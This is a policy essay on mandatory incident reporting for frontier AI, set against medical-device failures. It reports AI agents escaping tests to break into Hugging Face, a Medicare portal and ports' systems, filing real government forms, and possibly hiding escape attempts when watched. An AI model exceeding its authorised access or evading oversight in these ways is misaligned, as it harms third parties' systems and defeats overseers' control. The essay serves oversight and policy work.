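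SB 53 could reveal the same information indirectly in two ways. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The state can fine them for not following the framework, so a promise in it to report near misses would be enforceable, but the threat of a fine also gives a cautious company a reason to promise as little as possible.

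No general federal rule fills this gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, report that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the incident exposes data, harms consumers, affects investors or falls under an industry's own rules. All 50 states have data breach laws, but these protect only certain kinds of personal information. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened anyone's medical records in the Medicare portal, so a similar break-in at an American agency might not have triggered these laws.

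The states may revise their definitions, though California has made this harder. From January 2027, its technology department must recommend each year whether to change who counts as a frontier developer, but the review does not cover which incidents count. New York and Illinois require their agencies to recommend any changes needed to any part of their laws.

### The EU duty and OpenAI's reports

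OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the AI Act required this. Fischer and Presta write that the attack arguably fell outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the attack reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

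The Code of Practice is clearer. Developers that signed it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Act legal lists cyberattacks and the theft of model weights among the breaches. A developer's first report must include what it knows and note what is missing, which removes OpenAI's reason for making Services Australia wait.

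A second dispute concerns models that are not on the market. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and legislators are unsure how these rules apply to a model that escapes from a closed test and reaches real systems. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also notes that the EU's rules may not cover the prototype that OpenAI blamed. But a few of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The exemption makes sense for work that stays in the laboratory, but once a test has reached another company's servers, the victim has the same interest in a report whether or not the developer planned to sell the model.

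OpenAI has been inconsistent about what it reports. It filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, although Hennis notes that the takeover did not obviously meet the legal threshold. Hennis suggests that reading the law narrowly would have looked bad just after OpenAI had admitted it needed to disclose more. The Code also makes filing less risky by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". But neither OpenAI nor the Commission would say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came "without undue delay". Reuters, which Hennis cites, reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the takeover for weeks before they disclosed it.

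A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, which involved the software library RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. When a developer can plausibly read the law either way, the regulator learns mainly about the incidents the developer is willing to report.

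In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, announced that the AI Office had requested information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews article, reports that the requests went to OpenAI over the Hugging Face case and to Anthropic over its agents' entry into three organizations. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. Fischer and Presta describe this step as opening an investigation into the Hugging Face case. A request for information is an early stage of enforcement, however, not a finding that either company broke the law.

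METR's reviewers could examine only what OpenAI had agreed to. The AI Office has the legal power to demand more, and can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers.

### Protecting employees who speak up

A reporting law depends on the company to recognize an incident and admit it, and employees can expose a company that fails to do so. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who warns the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

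If an employee shows in court that a warning they gave contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates and share the warnings with directors every quarter. The duty to inform directors addresses a problem at both Guidant and OpenAI, where important facts did not reach the people who could act on them. Illinois adopted similar protections and added its emergency management agency to the list of authorities that employees may contact. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's existing whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the act.

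The American protections are narrow. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed a strange log entry while doing other work might not qualify. Neither law specially protects an employee who warns a journalist or the victim of a break-in, and a danger that harms users one at a time does not count as a catastrophic risk. An employee worried about how a chatbot treats suicidal users would probably have to rely on general employment law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

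### What companies tell investors

US securities law also requires public companies to disclose some incidents and risks, though these duties are not designed to warn the people who might be harmed. Companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. They must also describe their main business risks in regular filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

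*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) tested how well these filings reflect the harms AI has already caused. The researchers began with 9,001 AI incidents, of which 2,230 involved at least one company registered with the SEC. They analysed 1,901 incidents for which the companies had filings from before and after the event. For each, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk only before the incident, only after it, both before and after, or never. If an incident involved two companies, such as a developer and a customer using its model, disclosure by either counted.

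The researchers sorted the risks into seven broad domains and found that in 42 percent of incidents, or about 800, the company had never disclosed a risk in the relevant domain. In 26 percent, or about 490, the company's filings had never mentioned any AI harm.

The test was generous to companies because a general sentence about a type of risk counted even if the filing never mentioned the incident. A company could pass by warning investors about "cybersecurity risks from AI" without revealing that its own agent had broken into a hospital. But omitting a risk does not prove that a company illegally hid anything. Many AI incidents are too small to affect a large company's profits, and investors would gain little from reading about each one. The results mainly show that investor filings are a poor substitute for safety reports.

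### The case for a high threshold

Legislators had reasons to set a high threshold for reporting, and the history of medical device reporting supports some of those reasons. The FDA created its summary reporting programme because it was receiving more device reports than its few reviewers could usefully read. AI agents often misbehave in training, and a developer may run huge numbers of them. If developers had to report every attempt to get around a restriction, a small state office could easily miss the few that mattered.

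Cost is another concern. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted to learn about serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But the law already spares most small companies, because few can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For those that can, a report with a date and a few sentences would cost little. Investigating what happened is more expensive, but a responsible developer should do that anyway. A broad duty to report could discourage some of that investigation, especially if a company must report only what it finds in tests it chooses to run. Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for risk assessments so that a company cannot avoid reporting by testing less.

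The strongest objection is that reports may expose security weaknesses. An account of how an agent entered the Medicare portal could have helped a criminal do the same before Services Australia fixed the weakness. California says it keeps reports secret because the information "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This risk justifies delaying publication of the technical details, but not withholding them from the regulator, and still less from the owner of the vulnerable system, who needs them to fix it.

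Arnold and Llerena would require reports on a wider range of incidents but make the paperwork lighter. A developer dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice first and a fuller report later, while less urgent incidents could wait for a periodic report. They would also let regulators adjust the list of reportable events as some kinds of behaviour become familiar.

Congress is considering a broader trigger for reporting. Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Under their state laws, California and New York may let developers comply by following a federal reporting rule at least as strict as their own. Illinois would also require the federal rule to include independent audits.

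## Which device rules would work for AI

On the five dates, the implant and AI cases compare as follows.

| Case | First internal record | Recognition | Regulator told | People exposed told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidant's Prizm | By April 2002 | April 2002 by those who redesigned it; March 2004 by the chief medical officer | Single failures earlier; in full, June 2005 | May 2005 | May 2005 |
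| Guidant's Renewal | By early 2004 | By August 2004 | Single failures earlier; in full, June 2005 | Misleadingly in March 2005; in full, June 2005 | June 2005 |
| DePuy's ASR hip | By 2007 | By May 2008, or 2010 by the company's account | Australia: September 2007, by the registry; US: recall in August 2010 | Surgeons partly from 2007; patients from August 2010 | From 2006 by the registry; August 2010 by DePuy |
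| Ethicon's mesh | By 1998 for the slings | The same date | Incompletely | Partly from 1998; more fully in 2015 | October 2008, by the FDA |
| PIP's breast implants | By October 2002 | The same date | Never by PIP; inspectors found out in March 2010 | March 2010, by the regulator | March 2010, by the regulator |
| GPT-4o's April update | Before April 24, 2025 | By April 27 | None known | From April 27 | From April 27 |
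| GPT-4o and users in distress | Disputed | Disputed; May 2, 2025 at the latest | None known | In general terms in May 2025; more fully in August | The same, with estimates in October |
| Hugging Face break-in | Late May 2026 for warning signs; July 20 for the break-in | July 20 | EU's AI Office, date unpublished | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
| Medicare break-in | By August 12, 2026 | By August 12 | None known, apart from the email to Services Australia | September 10 | September 23, by the prime minister |

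In nearly every case, the company had a record of problems before it warned anyone, and outsiders usually made the problems public. The delays varied widely. Guidant warned doctors about the Prizm 37 months after redesigning it, and Ethicon took 17 years to expand its warnings about slings. OpenAI told Hugging Face about one break-in on the day it recognized it, but told Services Australia about the other at least 29 days after documenting it.

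This comparison probably makes AI developers look better than they should. Courts, prosecutors and an outside panel worked out most of the implant dates from internal documents, whereas most of the AI dates come from OpenAI. Nobody outside the developers can count the incidents they have recorded but not published. The implant makers also had sales of the product to protect, while OpenAI did not in the Medicare case. An implant patient knows that she has an implant, but Services Australia did not know that OpenAI's agent had been in its system.

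### Proposals for AI

Several groups have suggested how to adapt reporting rules to AI. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, responds to the Hugging Face case. California officials said the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, and EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The brief makes seven recommendations, most of which have a rough counterpart in device rules.

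| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest device rule |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Malfunction reports |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Safety reports from clinical trials |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | FDA inspections |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Unique codes on device labels |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Complaint files |
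| Pilot safe harbours (legal protection) for candid, early reports | Keeping mandatory reports out of evidence in civil suits |
| Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons | Reports on corrections and removals |

Academic proposals draw more openly on medicine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape the state's law, cites the US systems for reporting harm from drugs and vaccines. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford University, compares 11 American reporting systems, including those for medical products, aviation and cybersecurity. It recommends requiring developers to report, letting everyone else report voluntarily, and giving the public some access to the data.

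### Near misses

The FDA's presumption that a malfunction will happen again suits AI even better than it suits medical devices. A cracked seal may affect only one batch of pumps, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so whatever led one agent to break into a website is present in every other copy.

Until recently, AI had no agreed definition of a malfunction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, now offers one. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not an outsider is affected. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

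*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice form failed to load, so the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and nobody was hurt, so a law that requires reports only after an injury would not have applied, but Anthropic told the government anyway.

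The main disagreement is over how much reporting to require. GovAI wants reports on near misses to be compulsory. Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring reports on a short list of severe events and leave the rest voluntary, because important reports could be overlooked among many minor ones. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* also suggested that near-miss reports should be voluntary.

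The FDA's experience with staplers and glucose meters supports the worry about the volume of reports, but voluntary reporting would leave out the companies a regulator most needs to hear from. A better rule would divide reports by what the agent did. The developer would file an individual report if the agent reached an outside system without permission, took control of an internal one or disabled its monitoring. For attempts that its safeguards stopped, the developer would send a quarterly count.

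Under that rule and a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had until July 8, 2026 to report that its agents had taken over an internal service on July 5. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. A regulator would probably not have read the report and intervened in those three days. But to write it, somebody would have had to explain what the agents had been doing, which OpenAI's leaders had not understood when they let the tests resume.

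Near-miss reporting also carries a risk for AI that it does not carry for devices, because a defibrillator's wiring does not behave differently during an inspection. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that a developer under pressure to report fewer escapes could train its model not to attempt them, or accidentally train it to attempt them only when nobody is watching. Either would reduce the number of reports. A falling count of near misses is therefore good news only if outsiders have also tested the model in ways it could not easily recognize as tests.

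### A model quietly patched

The duty to report a correction starts when the company acts, so it works only if a regulator can establish when and why a product changed. AI developers easily meet this condition because they record changes to their software, usually with the reason for each one.

A duty to report any change that reduces a risk would be difficult to apply to AI companies. They change their products constantly, and nearly every update includes some attempt to make the model safer, so the duty would cover almost every update.

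A narrower rule would require a report only when a developer makes a change in response to a recorded event or test result that suggests serious harm. The report would identify the versions before and after the change and the record that prompted it. Routine improvements could go in a monthly list. Guidant abused a similar distinction when it put its insulating sleeve in a yearly list of minor changes, so the regulator would need to check the lists against developers' internal records from time to time.

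If an AI developer keeps the old version of a model, an investigator can also put the same questions to both versions and measure whether a fix worked, a check that implants do not allow. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, propose something similar for medical AI whose output may shift over time. The product would be retested on the manufacturer's original test data after it goes on sale, often at first and less often if the results stay stable. This would take fairly little work, since the tests already exist. For general models, developers would also need to add new tests, because a model may do well on old questions that have become part of its training.

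### Counting uses as well as failures

Australia's joint registry could expose the ASR hip because it counted every operation and did not depend on DePuy. AI developers already count how often people use their models, so collecting the denominator for a rate of harm would take far less work than it did for hips. But outsiders can't see these counts, which Gailmard and colleagues list among the problems their own design leaves unsolved.

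Developers could give the regulator monthly figures on users, conversations and agent runs for each version. The regulator could then compare how often different companies' agents commit break-ins, if the companies searched their records equally well. It would need more than these figures to assess harms that also happen to people who never use AI.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests collecting individual reports about an AI system and looking for patterns among them. Its model is the US vaccine reporting system, where reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, exceeded the usual rate after COVID-19 vaccination. The method works well when a harm is rare and people think to report it, but less well when the harm is common and its cause is uncertain.

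Suppose a harm affects 10 in every 100,000 people each year, and a chatbot with 10 million users raises the rate among them by a tenth. Its users would then have 1,100 cases a year instead of 1,000. Chance typically moves a count of 1,000 by √1,000, or about 32, so a researcher with complete health records could probably detect the extra 100. But if people reported only one case in 50, the regulator would receive about 22 reports instead of 20. Chance typically moves a count of 20 by more than four, so the regulator couldn't distinguish the increase from chance.

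For harms like these, researchers need to link use of the product to what happened afterwards. Coleman and Pencina propose that hospitals using the same AI device share a registry, which would pool anonymized results and alert the FDA and the manufacturer. Hospitals can do this because they already hold the patients' records. General chatbots aren't run by hospitals, and linking private conversations to health records would be intrusive even with consent. A registry could therefore work well for medical AI, but questions about chatbots and mental health will need separate studies of volunteers.

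### A public database that does not help attackers

A public database like MAUDE lets outsiders look for problems that the regulator may have missed. All 11 systems that Gailmard and colleagues surveyed make at least some data public. Unlike a report about a hip implant, however, a report on how an AI agent entered a government website might help criminals.

Under a long-standing practice in software security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the two agree on time for a fix, and they publish the details afterwards. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, has drafted a similar scheme for AI agents called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Hugging Face helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

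Under the timetable described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would tell affected organizations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days "when appropriate", and an account of the repairs within 90. A company would have to report even if its agent thought it was in a simulation.

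The words "when appropriate" give the company too much discretion. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina proposes a better default, "reports confidential, lessons public". Exceptions would be narrow and time-limited, and the company involved would not be the only judge of whether publication was safe. The FDA's summary reporting programme, which lasted two decades, shows why exceptions need an end date.

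Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe a growing gap between established ways of disclosing software flaws and the needs of AI security. A programmer can often remove a bug by rewriting a few lines, but retraining a model may only make a dangerous behaviour rarer. A public report should therefore give the measured rate before and after the fix instead of calling the problem solved.

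The same fault may also affect several developers' models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that researchers often do not know where to send a report, and that the groups receiving reports rarely pass them on. Their open-source tool produces a standard report that users can send to several developers at once. Device regulators need this less, because a broken surgical stapler usually has one manufacturer.

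### Investigators with a right of entry

French inspectors exposed PIP's fraud when they visited its factory. The private certifier that PIP paid had missed it for years. AI investigators could in principle learn more than factory inspectors, since logs may preserve every command an agent gave. But METR's reviewers could examine only the weeks and questions that OpenAI had agreed to.

An investigator needs a legal right to documents and witnesses, an income that does not depend on the developer, and preserved evidence. GovAI's recommendations on outside investigations and data retention cover much of this. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had already proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. The usual model for such an agency is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel testimony.

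The closest bill in Congress omits this power. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require a developer to report losing control of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. But according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the office receiving the reports could not demand documents or question anyone. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced.

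The same commentary describes how easily an investigative board can be shut down when no statute established it. An executive order created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major hacks. The board had no power to compel evidence, but it produced a useful report on an intrusion at Microsoft. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo while it was investigating a breach of American telecom companies. An AI board created by executive order could be dissolved just as easily, perhaps during an embarrassing inquiry.

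### Finding the people exposed

AI developers mostly do not need an equivalent of product codes and implant cards to reach their own customers, because they can notify them by email or inside the app within hours.

Strangers are much harder to reach. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but could not tell whose agent it was. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable attribution. For ordinary use, this could mean an identifier that an agent presents to the websites it visits. An agent that is breaking in might not present one, so the developer's own logs would still matter. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to give outsiders a way to report incidents, so that a victim with a suspicious address in its logs knows whom to ask.

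For warnings in the other direction, governments could build on a pilot scheme at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Gailmard and colleagues report that the scheme has warned more than 7,600 organizations about weaknesses in their systems. A similar office could have called Services Australia on the day OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in.

A duty to notify victims can't help until the developer finds the incident. According to Hoefer, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. Police complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Only a duty to monitor agents and search their past runs would have shortened that period much.

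### Recalling a model

Recall works badly for implants because removing one requires surgery. It works much better for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw in about a day, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Two bills would let the US government order such a step. The FRONTIER Act would allow the commerce secretary to suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for 90. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power and require developers to keep the ability to slow down or stop their models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The FDA has not ordered a device recall since 1992, but its power to do so probably makes manufacturers more willing to act voluntarily.

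Withdrawing a model quickly also has drawbacks, because other companies build products on these models and some users rely on them emotionally. A regulator should usually prefer the smallest effective step, such as disabling one tool or returning to the previous version. The developer should also keep a copy of the withdrawn model for investigators.

A developer cannot recall a model whose weights are public, because people have copied the file to their own machines and the developer does not know who they are. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. The developer of such a model can publish a warning, release a safer version and ask websites to stop hosting the old one. This resembles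 an implant recall by letter, except that the developer has no list of addresses. Rules that depend on fixing problems after release are weak for these models, so testing before release has to count for more.

### Punishing silence and protecting reports

PIP's founder went to prison, but no individual at Guidant was charged, partly because the authorities could prove less about individuals there. AI companies' internal messages and logs should make such proof easier to get. A law could also help by requiring a named executive to sign each report and confirm that staff had searched for similar cases.

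Criminal penalties should apply to people who knowingly lie to a regulator or order staff to hide an incident, but not to people like the OpenAI responders who saw the agents' message board on June 27 and misjudged it.

Early reporters may also need protection. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to other developers. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested shielding companies from liability that results from taking part in a reporting scheme, with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. SAFE offers no such protection, although an Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback" from companies.

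Aviation is the usual precedent for granting immunity in exchange for reports. Accascina once flew into restricted airspace over California because another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction to remain clear, and he thought he had been cleared to enter. He promptly reported it to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, and received limited immunity for doing so. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not the pilot reports anything, whereas the public often knows nothing about an AI incident until the developer discloses it. This objection is serious because immunity serves the public well when silence is risky for the company, and silence is less risky in AI.

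The protection should therefore be limited. A company that reports on time could avoid a fine for the incident, and courts could keep the report out of evidence, as they generally do with device reports. Victims should still be able to sue using other evidence. American vaccine makers have broader protection, but a federal fund compensates many people injured by vaccines. Without such a fund, full immunity for AI developers would leave victims to cover their own losses.

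### Objections to the comparison

Critics can fairly say that AI models are not much like medical devices. People can agree when a hip implant has failed because it has one purpose, but a general model has many uses. Coleman and Pencina observe that even some medical AI gives different outputs for identical inputs, sometimes by design, and they argue that the FDA built its review system for predictable products. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) avoids part of this problem by defining an incident by its effects, as an event that caused harm or could have. That definition works for a break-in but less well for bad advice, which can harm one person and not another.

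It can also be unclear who counts as an AI system's manufacturer. One company may train a model, another may add tools to it, and a customer may give it a careless instruction. Matias and Zhang argue that rules aimed only at the developers of the most powerful models miss the open models and agents that many other people build and run. Gailmard and colleagues would rely on voluntary reports from companies further down the supply chain, but voluntary reports are only a small share of those the FDA receives. Businesses that run agents with access to money or other people's systems should probably have their own duty to report serious harm, at least to the developer.

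AI regulators also have much less capacity than the FDA, which overlooked Guidant's table of short circuits despite having inspectors, decades of product files and the power to keep a device off the market. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, a year when Amazon alone put $4 billion into Anthropic. Without staff to read the reports, a reporting law could do harm by reassuring the public that somebody is watching.

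Other fields may offer better lessons for some AI harms. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) takes nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research as its models, because it is concerned with threats to national security. These fields are a closer match for an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, since the event is sudden and the priority is to contain it and find the cause. Implants are a closer match for harm that chatbots may do to their users over months, where no single case proves the cause and someone has to compare rates of harm. AI regulators need both kinds of system, and a rule that works for one will often fail for the other.

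### An incident under the adapted rules

Suppose a developer runs an agent that tracks freight for small importers. On Monday, March 1, 2027, a monitor flags a run in which the agent could not find a container, guessed a password and entered a port's booking system. At 10 a.m. an engineer notes that nobody had given the agent a login. The 72-hour deadline starts then, because the rule treats anything an employee knows as known to the developer.

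That afternoon the head of safety reads the note, understands the danger and switches off the agent's ability to log in to websites. Her team searches all 600,000 runs of the current version and finds that agents entered two more ports. On Tuesday the company calls the security officers at all three ports, gives them the times and addresses, and says it does not yet know what the agents read.

The company sends the regulator a confidential report on Wednesday, a day before the deadline. In it, the company names the version, reports three entries in 600,000 runs (five per million), and lists what it has not yet established.

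On Friday, March 5, the developer releases a new version trained not to guess passwords. It has ten working days, until March 19, to file a correction report.

On March 9 one of the ports finds an earlier entry in its logs. The developer had missed it by searching only English-language pages. A wider search finds two more entries at other ports, which brings the total to six, or ten per million runs. The developer calls those ports and amends its report. The regulator sends a short description to other developers, and one of them finds the same behaviour in its own agent.

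The correction report arrives on March 18 with test results. In 10,000 trials of a similar task, the old version guessed a password 40 times and the new one never did. By the rule of three, the new version's true rate in that test could still be as high as three in 10,000, so the regulator has an outside laboratory run a larger test on both versions.

On March 31 the developer publishes the dates, the version, and the number of entries and runs. It leaves out how the agent guessed the passwords, because one port has not yet replaced its login system. The regulator agrees to this until May 30, when the full account becomes public.

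The developer pays no fine because it reported on time, but the ports can use their own logs to sue for the cost of checking their systems. If a manager had told the engineer on March 1 to delete her note, the company would have lost its protection and the manager could have faced prosecution. If the developer had released the model's weights, it could have issued the same warning and repair, but not switched off other people's copies, counted how often those copies ran or notified the ports whose systems they had entered.
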